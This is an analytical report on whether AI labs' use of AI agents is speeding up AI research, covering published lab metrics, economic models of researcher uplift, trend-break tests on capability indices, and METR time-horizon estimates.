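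Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on research and engineering in August. Its monitors blocked over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that agents made that month, or about one in 47,000. This isn't a rate of errors or dangerous behaviour, since it counts only what the monitors stopped. The number of agents confirms that Anthropic uses AI heavily, but it doesn't measure how much research they do, since an agent might be running a major experiment or waiting for a file to load.

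For compute, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. The safety share doesn't tell us why models are improving, but the two figures together give a useful limit. The safety work within AI-driven R&D can't use more compute than all safety work combined. If both figures cover the same pool of compute, AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of it:

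0.12 × AI-driven share ≤ 0.06, so AI-driven share ≤ 0.5

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic chose to publish compute figures partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But according to Globaia, Anthropic later dropped METR's planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusions. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to such metrics.

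### Why more data may not settle the dispute

New data may not settle where automation is heading, because each camp at Toner and colleagues' workshop could explain away contrary evidence. For example, AI's trouble with using a mouse and keyboard could reflect limited general intelligence or just poor software tools.

The two camps could disagree about Anthropic's 26% in the same way, because the figure fits both views. People who expect an explosion can extrapolate from the six-month rise, while those who expect a plateau can answer that Claude took over the easiest quarter of the work first.

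Philosophers call this underdetermination, and Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* compares it to two cases in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, he proposed another planet, but it didn't exist, and the problem lay in Newton's theory. Nobody could have known in advance that the same reasoning would succeed in the first case and fail in the second. Jang worries that decisive evidence about automated research may come too late for people to prepare.

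This is a strong argument about forecasts but a much weaker one about the present. People who disagree about whether AI will ever set a lab's research agenda can still agree on how much compute the lab's agents used last month, or whether its researchers now spend most of the day reviewing AI's work. The signals in the table are mainly useful for identifying the cause of an acceleration that has already begun.

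Data on researchers' tasks could also narrow the dispute about the future. If a fixed set of human tasks limits progress, we would expect researchers to spend a growing share of their time on those tasks, whereas if automation keeps creating new work for people, we would expect them to keep taking on tasks that nobody did before. Toner and colleagues therefore recommend watching how the tasks change. They also place research abilities in a sequence, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy. The time AI takes to master each ability gives some indication of when it will master strategy, though strategy may be much harder than the others.

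### What chips, power and satellite images reveal

Outsiders can study a lab's data centres without its permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips). The site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI used satellite images, a model for estimating power from cooling equipment, company disclosures, and estimates of which chips were available and how efficient they are.

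Each of these sources covers only part of the problem. Images show buildings and cooling equipment, which limit how much power the computers can use. Estimating computing capacity from power also requires knowing which chips are inside. Epoch AI believes Horinger uses two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910, and by its estimates each H100-equivalent there needs about 2.1 kilowatts. If the chips were twice as efficient, the same building with the same cooling could hold twice the computing capacity.

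Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. Horinger's estimated capacity in November 2026 is about 27% of that. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so today's largest is probably much further ahead. A training run that used all of New Carlisle's June 2025 capacity for one month would take about 3.7 months at Horinger, assuming both sites used their chips equally well. This limits what anyone could train at Horinger alone, regardless of what Huawei says.

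But the comparison can't show what either site is used for. The same building could be used to train one large model, run thousands of experiments, host research agents or answer customers' questions. A data centre's user may also differ from its owner. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. An observer who credited every data centre to its owner would underestimate Anthropic's compute and overestimate SpaceXAI's.

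Spending and chip supply can help outsiders estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate combines research, training and serving customers, so outsiders can't use it to tell automated research from ordinary scaling.

Suppose a lab has a million H100-equivalents, with 500,000 serving customers, 300,000 training models, 150,000 running experiments and 50,000 running agents. If it moves 150,000 from training to agents, the agents have four times as much compute and training has half as much. The buildings stay the same and the power use and bill hardly change, so an outsider would miss a major shift towards automated research.

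The total limits the compute available for each use, but only loosely. If the lab expands to 1.5 million and puts all of the new compute into training, its training compute rises from 300,000 to 800,000, or 2.7 times. So outsiders who know that the total grew by only half still can't rule out a large increase in training compute as the cause of faster progress. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, as Lorica reports, because it had the company's internal data.

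### The signals that discriminate best

The most useful signal of faster research is capability at fixed training compute, measured over several models with new tests. A steady acceleration in this measure would be evidence that the gains did not come from more training compute, benchmark tuning or a single new method. The acceleration could still come from more staff or more compute for experiments, so we would also need to know whether those had grown faster than before.

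Three signals best separate AI's contribution from people's: the share of research decisions AI makes, how researchers spend their time, and how much compute internal agents use relative to customers. If these changed first, and capability at fixed compute then began to rise faster without faster growth in staff or experiment compute, automated research would be the most likely explanation. Companies hold nearly all of this evidence.

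Frequent publications and releases are consistent with every explanation. Rising output with a flat headcount is almost as uninformative, because it rules out only a larger staff. A higher capital share could come from agents or bigger training runs, and more experiments per researcher could come from agents or more experiment compute. Hiring is ambiguous until automation is well advanced.

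## How much faster is research when AI writes most of the code?

The companies don't publish most of the data that would identify automated research, but they do publish figures on how much work their AI does. Anthropic counts lines of code, while OpenAI counts hours of agent work and the cost of running the agents. These figures don't measure the speed of research. Estimating speed from them requires a series of assumptions, and almost every one lowers the estimate.

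### What the activity figures count

Anthropic's best-known figure is an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor from 2021 to 2024, when output per person was flat, to the second quarter of 2026. Output per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Merged code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase, so the figure excludes scripts and experiments that people run once and throw away.

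The figure is an average, although Anthropic describes it as the output of "the typical engineer". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that it is the total amount of code divided by the number of people who wrote any code in the previous twelve months. A minority of people running many agents could account for most of the rise. The codebase also includes Anthropic's products, and new product code may do little for research.

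OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. But running time doesn't measure how much the agents got done.

The spending figures also measure inputs. The median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it), and one in ten used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

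OpenAI's "research intern" milestone, which the company judged by its own measurements, covers the kinds of task agents can do, but not how often they succeed or how much time they save. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Adding the 3.1 agent days to each human day would give OpenAI 4.1 times as much research labour only if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's. Even then, the effect would be like hiring more people, which helps less than making the existing people faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls the first parallel labour acceleration and the second serial labour acceleration. Researcher uplift here means the serial kind. Anthropic's code figure is a better starting point for estimating uplift, because it compares output before and after the agents arrived.

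### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

Kwa used the code figure to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. The estimate is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR dispute it. It starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

Y = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Y is research output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, then:

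uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

Eight times the code gives less than three times the output because each addition of code helps less when nothing else has grown. The uplift depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. It would be 1.9 if that share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%. Kwa acknowledges that a thorough analysis should vary β.

An uplift of 2.83 is possible even if coding is half of the work, because researchers can choose projects that use more code when it takes less effort to produce. For example, they can build and test six versions of an idea when they would previously have built one. Amdahl's law would cap the gain at two only if the project stayed the same. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the additional code increases research output, though at a diminishing rate.

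### Why it hardly matters whether code can replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. In reality they might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more code is nearly useless without more thinking to go with it. Or they might be substitutes, so that researchers can test everything and think less about what to test. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

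Y = [β × code^ρ + (1−β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes, and at exactly 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Kwa assumes researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, then calculates how much faster coding must have become for code output to rise eightfold.

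| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is 0.5, researchers cut their coding time from 50% to 17% because other work limits their progress. To produce eight times the code in a third of the time, they need each hour of coding to yield about 23 times as much. They spend 83% of their time on other work, up from 50%, so they do 1.66 times as much of it. Combining 8 times the code with 1.66 times the other work gives an uplift of 2.75.

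When σ is 3, researchers spend nearly all their time coding because code can replace most other work. Their coding hours have almost doubled, so each hour needs to yield only 4.2 times as much code. Code is more valuable in this case, but AI raises coding productivity by less. The two effects nearly cancel, and the uplift is 3.07.

The eightfold rise in code also rules out the most extreme bottleneck, in which code and other work must grow in fixed proportion. With coding as half the job, even infinitely fast coding could then only double the amount of code, because all the time saved would go into the other half. Kwa also considers a σ of 0.3 implausible, because Anthropic's researchers would then be spending only 3.5% of their time on coding.

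This stability is partly a coincidence. For values of σ near 1, the change in uplift is approximately:

change in ln(uplift) ≈ β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1)

M is the rise in code output. The part in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code output rose 20-fold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so the method will become less reliable as AI writes more code.

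### Wordy code and code of little value

The calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equivalent to a line from 2023. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it "sketchy". Dividing by it gives:

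8 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 4.4, and √4.4 ≈ 2.1

With 4.4 times as much code, the choice of σ matters slightly more, but the uplift stays between about 2.0 and 2.2 for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

The correction may be too large. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person has since grown by a further factor of 3.2, and Kwa's impression is that newer models don't write much wordier code than their predecessors. Even if the first 2.5-fold rise was all padding, the later growth alone would imply an uplift of about 1.8. Kwa notes that this could be wrong if AI writes code so fast that researchers stop reading it, because the code could then become bloated without anyone noticing.

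A harder problem is code that works but contributes little to research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. They would not have done either by hand. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would presumably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would greatly overstate their value.

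Such code must still have some minimum value. If AI cuts a task from 25 hours to one and a researcher thinks it is worth doing, the task must be worth at least as much as what the researcher would otherwise achieve in that one hour. This assumes that people choose their tasks sensibly, and Kwa concedes that they may not, because writing code with AI is often fun.

AI probably also helps more with routine code than with code where mistakes have serious consequences. To allow for this, Kwa split coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes work far less. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes coding would have to be 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster to produce eight times the code. The uplift would then be 2.49. Other plausible divisions give an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08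 after the correction for wordiness.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree, accepts that an uplift of two is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much real code and an uplift of only 1.6, which the public data doesn't rule out.

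All these estimates assume that AI helps only with coding, which is too pessimistic. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Some evidence suggests that it does help with other work. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers at 129 points where they had gone off course. Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time, according to another Claude model that could see how each session ended. But at points where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude can help researchers avoid some dead ends, but this isn't evidence that it could replace their judgment.

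### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers who work faster still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt's rough formula for this is:

R&D speedup = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour is the researcher uplift, and experiment compute is the factor by which the lab's experiment compute increases. To isolate the effect of AI, we hold experiment compute constant, so the compute term equals 1. An uplift of 2.83 then gives an R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77, and an uplift of 2.1 gives about 1.5.

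R&D speedup here refers to progress in algorithms and other software. The models also improve because labs train them on more compute, which faster researchers don't directly provide. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute, so:

speedup of overall progress = 2/3 × R&D speedup + 1/3

A speedup of 1.77 makes overall progress 1.51 times as fast, and a speedup of 1.5 makes it about 1.34 times as fast. So eight times as much code may make models improve only a third to a half faster. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written in April 2026, Greenblatt made a similar reduction from a lower starting point, converting a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering to a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speedup in overall progress.

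The exponent of 0.55 is a judgment, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much this matters.

| Labour exponent | R&D speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | R&D speedup at an uplift of 2.1 | Overall speedup at 2.83 | Overall speedup at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.17 |

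*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves out labour and treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to keep the model simple. On that assumption, no amount of uplift would speed up research unless AI also gave the lab more compute. This seems too extreme, because researchers also decide which experiments to run.

These speedups cover only AI's contribution. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about 5.1 times as large, but AI labour would account for only a doubling. A lab could therefore stay below a threshold for AI's contribution while its research accelerated greatly.

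### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. She asks how much faster AI must have made researchers if it caused the doubling.

Progress comes from both compute multipliers and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, any speedup has to come from the multipliers. If they used to account for two-thirds of progress, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they used to account for half, they would have to grow three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

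Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of the increase in the speed multiplier. Doubling the multiplier takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. If research now goes faster while hiring continues at its old rate, AI has to provide more and more labour to sustain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift might be around tenfold, though it could be much more or less. Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, but self-reports are weak evidence.

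Greenblatt's formula seems to require a much smaller uplift than Cotra's range of four to nine, mostly because the two measure different things. Solving labour^0.55 = 2 gives an uplift of about 3.5, the figure that Kwa compares with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. That would double only algorithmic progress, whereas Cotra asks what would double overall progress, including the part that comes from training compute. By Greenblatt's estimate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3, well within Cotra's range. Small differences in the exponents explain the rest of the disagreement.

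Anthropic's threshold also concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison. By this measure, the eightfold rise in code was further from the threshold than Kwa's note suggests. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, would require an uplift of about eight. In April, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which would be about 40, based on the uplift of four from its staff survey. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate, and by his formula an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

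Code alone is unlikely to explain an uplift as large as Cotra's. In Kwa's basic model, an uplift of 5.3 would require 28 times as much code, and an uplift of ten would require 100 times as much. Part of the gap comes from timing, because the code figure is for spring and METR's estimate runs to October. Code per person grew by 38% between the first and second quarters. At that rate it would reach about 15 times the old level by the end of the year, which would give an uplift of 3.9 and an overall speedup of about 1.7. A full doubling would require either that AI also help substantially with work other than coding or that some of the acceleration come from something else.

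The backward calculation depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI made overall progress 1.5 times as fast and other causes accounted for the rest of the acceleration, the required uplift falls to about three, close to Kwa's estimate from the code.

### The data that would narrow the range

The range of two to three for uplift in spring 2026 depends mainly on β and on how much of the new code is useful, and little on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. The labour exponent matters most when converting uplift into research speed. With uplift fixed at 2.83, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the R&D speedup from 1.37 to 2.07.

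Anthropic could settle some of this with records it probably already has. Data on how researchers divided their time before AI would give β directly, and comparing that with how they divide it now would show whether σ is above or below 1. To measure wordiness, the company could take samples of code from 2023 and 2026, remove every line the program doesn't need to work, and compare how much remains. It could also count research code separately from product code, and check how much of the research code was still in use a few months later.

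The exponent is harder to measure because labs usually add staff and compute at the same time. The best evidence would come from changing only one of them, for example by giving some teams twice the usual experiment compute for several months and counting the improvements that make it into the next model. An accidental change in compute is less useful. OpenAI's compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply after it shut down part of its training system on 20 July, but its researchers spent the following weeks adapting to the new restrictions, which disrupted their work too.

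## Has AI progress sped up, and could the public data show it?

Judging from Anthropic's code output, AI had sped up the company's overall progress by perhaps a third to a half as of spring 2026. If so, its models should eventually improve faster too, and outsiders can test the ones it releases. But each lab releases only a few leading models a year, and each test score is uncertain by several points.

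### Fitting two lines

The usual way to look for an acceleration is a trend-break test. An analyst plots the best models' scores against their dates, picks a date for the break, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it. The slope ratio compares the two lines:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and 2 means it has doubled. With few models, the ratio can depend heavily on the date.

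Anthropic ran this test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using the AECI, its own version of the capability index. It counted only Claude models that had set a new company record, each at its best setting, and tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind these figures. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

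The old slope is nearly the same in both cases, so almost all of the difference comes from the new one. When the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the new slope mostly reflects how much better that model was than its predecessor and how soon Anthropic announced it. The gain was about 8 points in two months, or 48 points a year, according to the post's by-eye reading of Anthropic's chart. The fitted slope is higher, perhaps because the reading is off. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the pace would have been 32 points a year.

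Anthropic checked its result by removing groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was first released. Its greatest remaining uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered Mythos Preview's score. The score also had wider error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

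Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who said they had no significant help from AI, but it would not publish the details. Some staff had claimed early on that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different from what they had described. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

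Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which it put about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Size may explain the difference. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A lab can't keep making such large jumps in size, so the faster pace might not last. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a rough guess at Mythos Preview's training compute that is close to the industry's long-run trend.

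### How many models it takes to see a doubling

Suppose a lab's models have been improving by 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. Suppose also that single models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is a reasonable figure, since Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for the leading models of late 2025 mostly extend two to five points on either side. The standard error, which is the typical error in the new slope, is:

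slope error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances between each model's date and the average date)

Four models released over six months might come out in months 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their average release date is month 3, so they are 3, 1, 1 and 3 months away from it. In years, the squares of these distances add up to 0.139, and the standard error of the slope is 3 ÷ √0.139 ≈ 8 points a year. The slope has risen by 15 points a year, which is less than two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a change seriously. An observer using that threshold would miss the doubling more than half the time.

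| Models after the break | Period | Slope error (points a year) | Doubling, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 6 months | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 8 months | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 12 months | 3.6 | 4.2 |

More models in the same six months hardly help detect a doubling in the pace of progress, but six models spread over a year make it obvious. Smaller accelerations take longer to detect. If progress became 1.5 times as fast, the upper end of the estimate from Anthropic's code, the increase would barely reach two standard errors after a year.

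These figures assume that we know the old slope exactly and that the models' errors are independent. In practice, the old slope has some error, and the models' errors can be correlated. For example, if a new set of benchmarks happens to suit a lab's recent models, all of them score too high, and testing more of them doesn't correct the error.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the break date in advance. If the analyst instead tried ten dates and the tests were independent, each with a 2.3% chance of passing two standard errors by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 21%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower than 21%, but still higher than 2.3%.

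### The acceleration of 2024

The clearest break in the public data is the 90% acceleration in the ECI that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The rise of reasoning models, which roughly coincided with both changes, is an ordinary explanation for the ECI's acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and a coding test called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. This is a better test than comparing how well the curves fit the full data, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

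Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Within the same few months, labs also began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them, so the data can't separate the effects of these changes. Together, the changes amount to a new method and more compute, but a trend-break test would have given the same result if AI had been doing the research.

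WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the work labs have been training models to do. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. But the other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

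Several curves that bend steadily upward predicted almost as well as the two lines. Forecasts depend on which shape is used, because a hyperbola implies that the pace will keep rising instead of staying at its new level, as it would with a straight line.

### Time horizons are doubling faster

METR's time horizons grow by multiplication, so a steady trend has a constant doubling time, and an acceleration shortens it. To convert a doubling time into yearly growth:

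growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 6.4 months for the whole period since 2019 and about 4.3 months for models since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, the best public models could complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours.

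| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, all models | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Public time horizons don't clearly show that progress sped up again during 2026. METR changed its tasks between the estimates in the table, and the estimates cover different periods. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated a growth rate of about 10 times a year, up from about three before 2024, and METR found the same pace in November. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of labs' compute that it could no longer grow faster than the total. Growth had not slowed by November.

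The horizon of a single new model is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November pace. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was far too conservative. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, although METR measured it on new, harder tasks.

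The intervals are wide partly because there are too few long tasks. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. When a model passes nearly all of them, its score depends on a few failures. Fitting other reasonable statistical curves also lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons (the length of task they complete four times out of five) by up to 100%.

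Doubling times are much more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR used faster people to time the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short and progress would look slower than it was.

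Equal multiples of human task time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so they had probably crossed this easy stretch not long before. Some of the apparent acceleration of 2024 may therefore come from measuring progress in human task time. This can't explain the 2026 pace, because the leading models are now far beyond 30 minutes.

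Performance on well-defined tasks may also exaggerate progress in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of research project a model can handle, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because Naam extrapolated the horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's own measurements. Staff may also give better models harder work, which would limit any rise in the models' success rate. METR did find progress on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those with checkable answers.

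### One jump at Mythos, or a faster trend?

Using only Anthropic's public models, one can argue that its progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz calls this a valid claim, though he was always sceptical of it. He argues that it fails once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

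When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public data could not distinguish a single jump from a faster pace of progress. Suppose Anthropic's pace had doubled from 15 to 30 points a year when Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. By the Mythos Preview announcement, a little over four months later, its best model would have been 5.5 points above the old trend. Mythos Preview was actually 5.8 points above it, which fits both explanations equally well. After eight months, the faster pace would put the newest model 10 points above the old trend, while a single jump would leave it about 6 points above. That roughly 4-point gap is close to the scatter of a single model. After eleven months, the gap would be 8 points.

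Results from unreleased models show the later part of the curve, where the two accounts differ most, months before public data do. They make it harder to explain the curve as a single jump, but unreleased models have to be dated the same way as public ones. If an analyst dates older models by their release and newer ones by their first internal use, the time between them looks shorter and progress looks faster than it was.

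The apparent speed-up also depends on which models are compared. According to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos roughly on the public ECI's trend, while Anthropic's index shows about six months' progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent work. A reader points out in a comment on the article that the outside estimates convert Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, which also includes OpenAI's and Google's models. On that view, Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration likewise falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models.

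Pooling data from several labs can also show an acceleration when no individual lab has sped up. On the ECI, Anthropic was improving by 18 points a year and OpenAI by 14. If Anthropic overtook OpenAI at those rates, the frontier would start to rise 29% faster. Todd describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

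### How long a loop could run before outsiders saw it

Suppose an automated research loop doubles a lab's pace of progress. The lab first has to train a model with the improved methods, which might take one to three months. It then holds the model back for six weeks to three and a half months, the range for Mythos Preview. Outsiders need another eight to twelve months of releases to see the new slope clearly. They would therefore see the doubling in public scores about 10 to 18 months after it began. By then, the lab would have made progress that would have taken 20 to 36 months at the old pace.

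Outsiders would detect a faster loop sooner. If the pace quadrupled, three models over four months would put the change at 3.5 standard errors, and outsiders could detect it after roughly 6 to 10 months. But the lab would have made about two to three and a half years' worth of progress by then, so detecting the loop sooner wouldn't mean catching it at an earlier stage.

Testing can add to the delay. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may not measure a model until some time after release, or at all. Better access doesn't always mean faster publication. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, but they came out with the model's system card on 9 November. METR had extensive internal data when it found that Anthropic might already have crossed its acceleration threshold by 15 July, but that finding came out nearly four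 months after that date, on 5 November.

A model's score is also weak evidence of how much that model will speed up research. Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview's score reflects any help earlier models gave in building it. Mythos Preview's own effect on research could appear only in its successors' scores.

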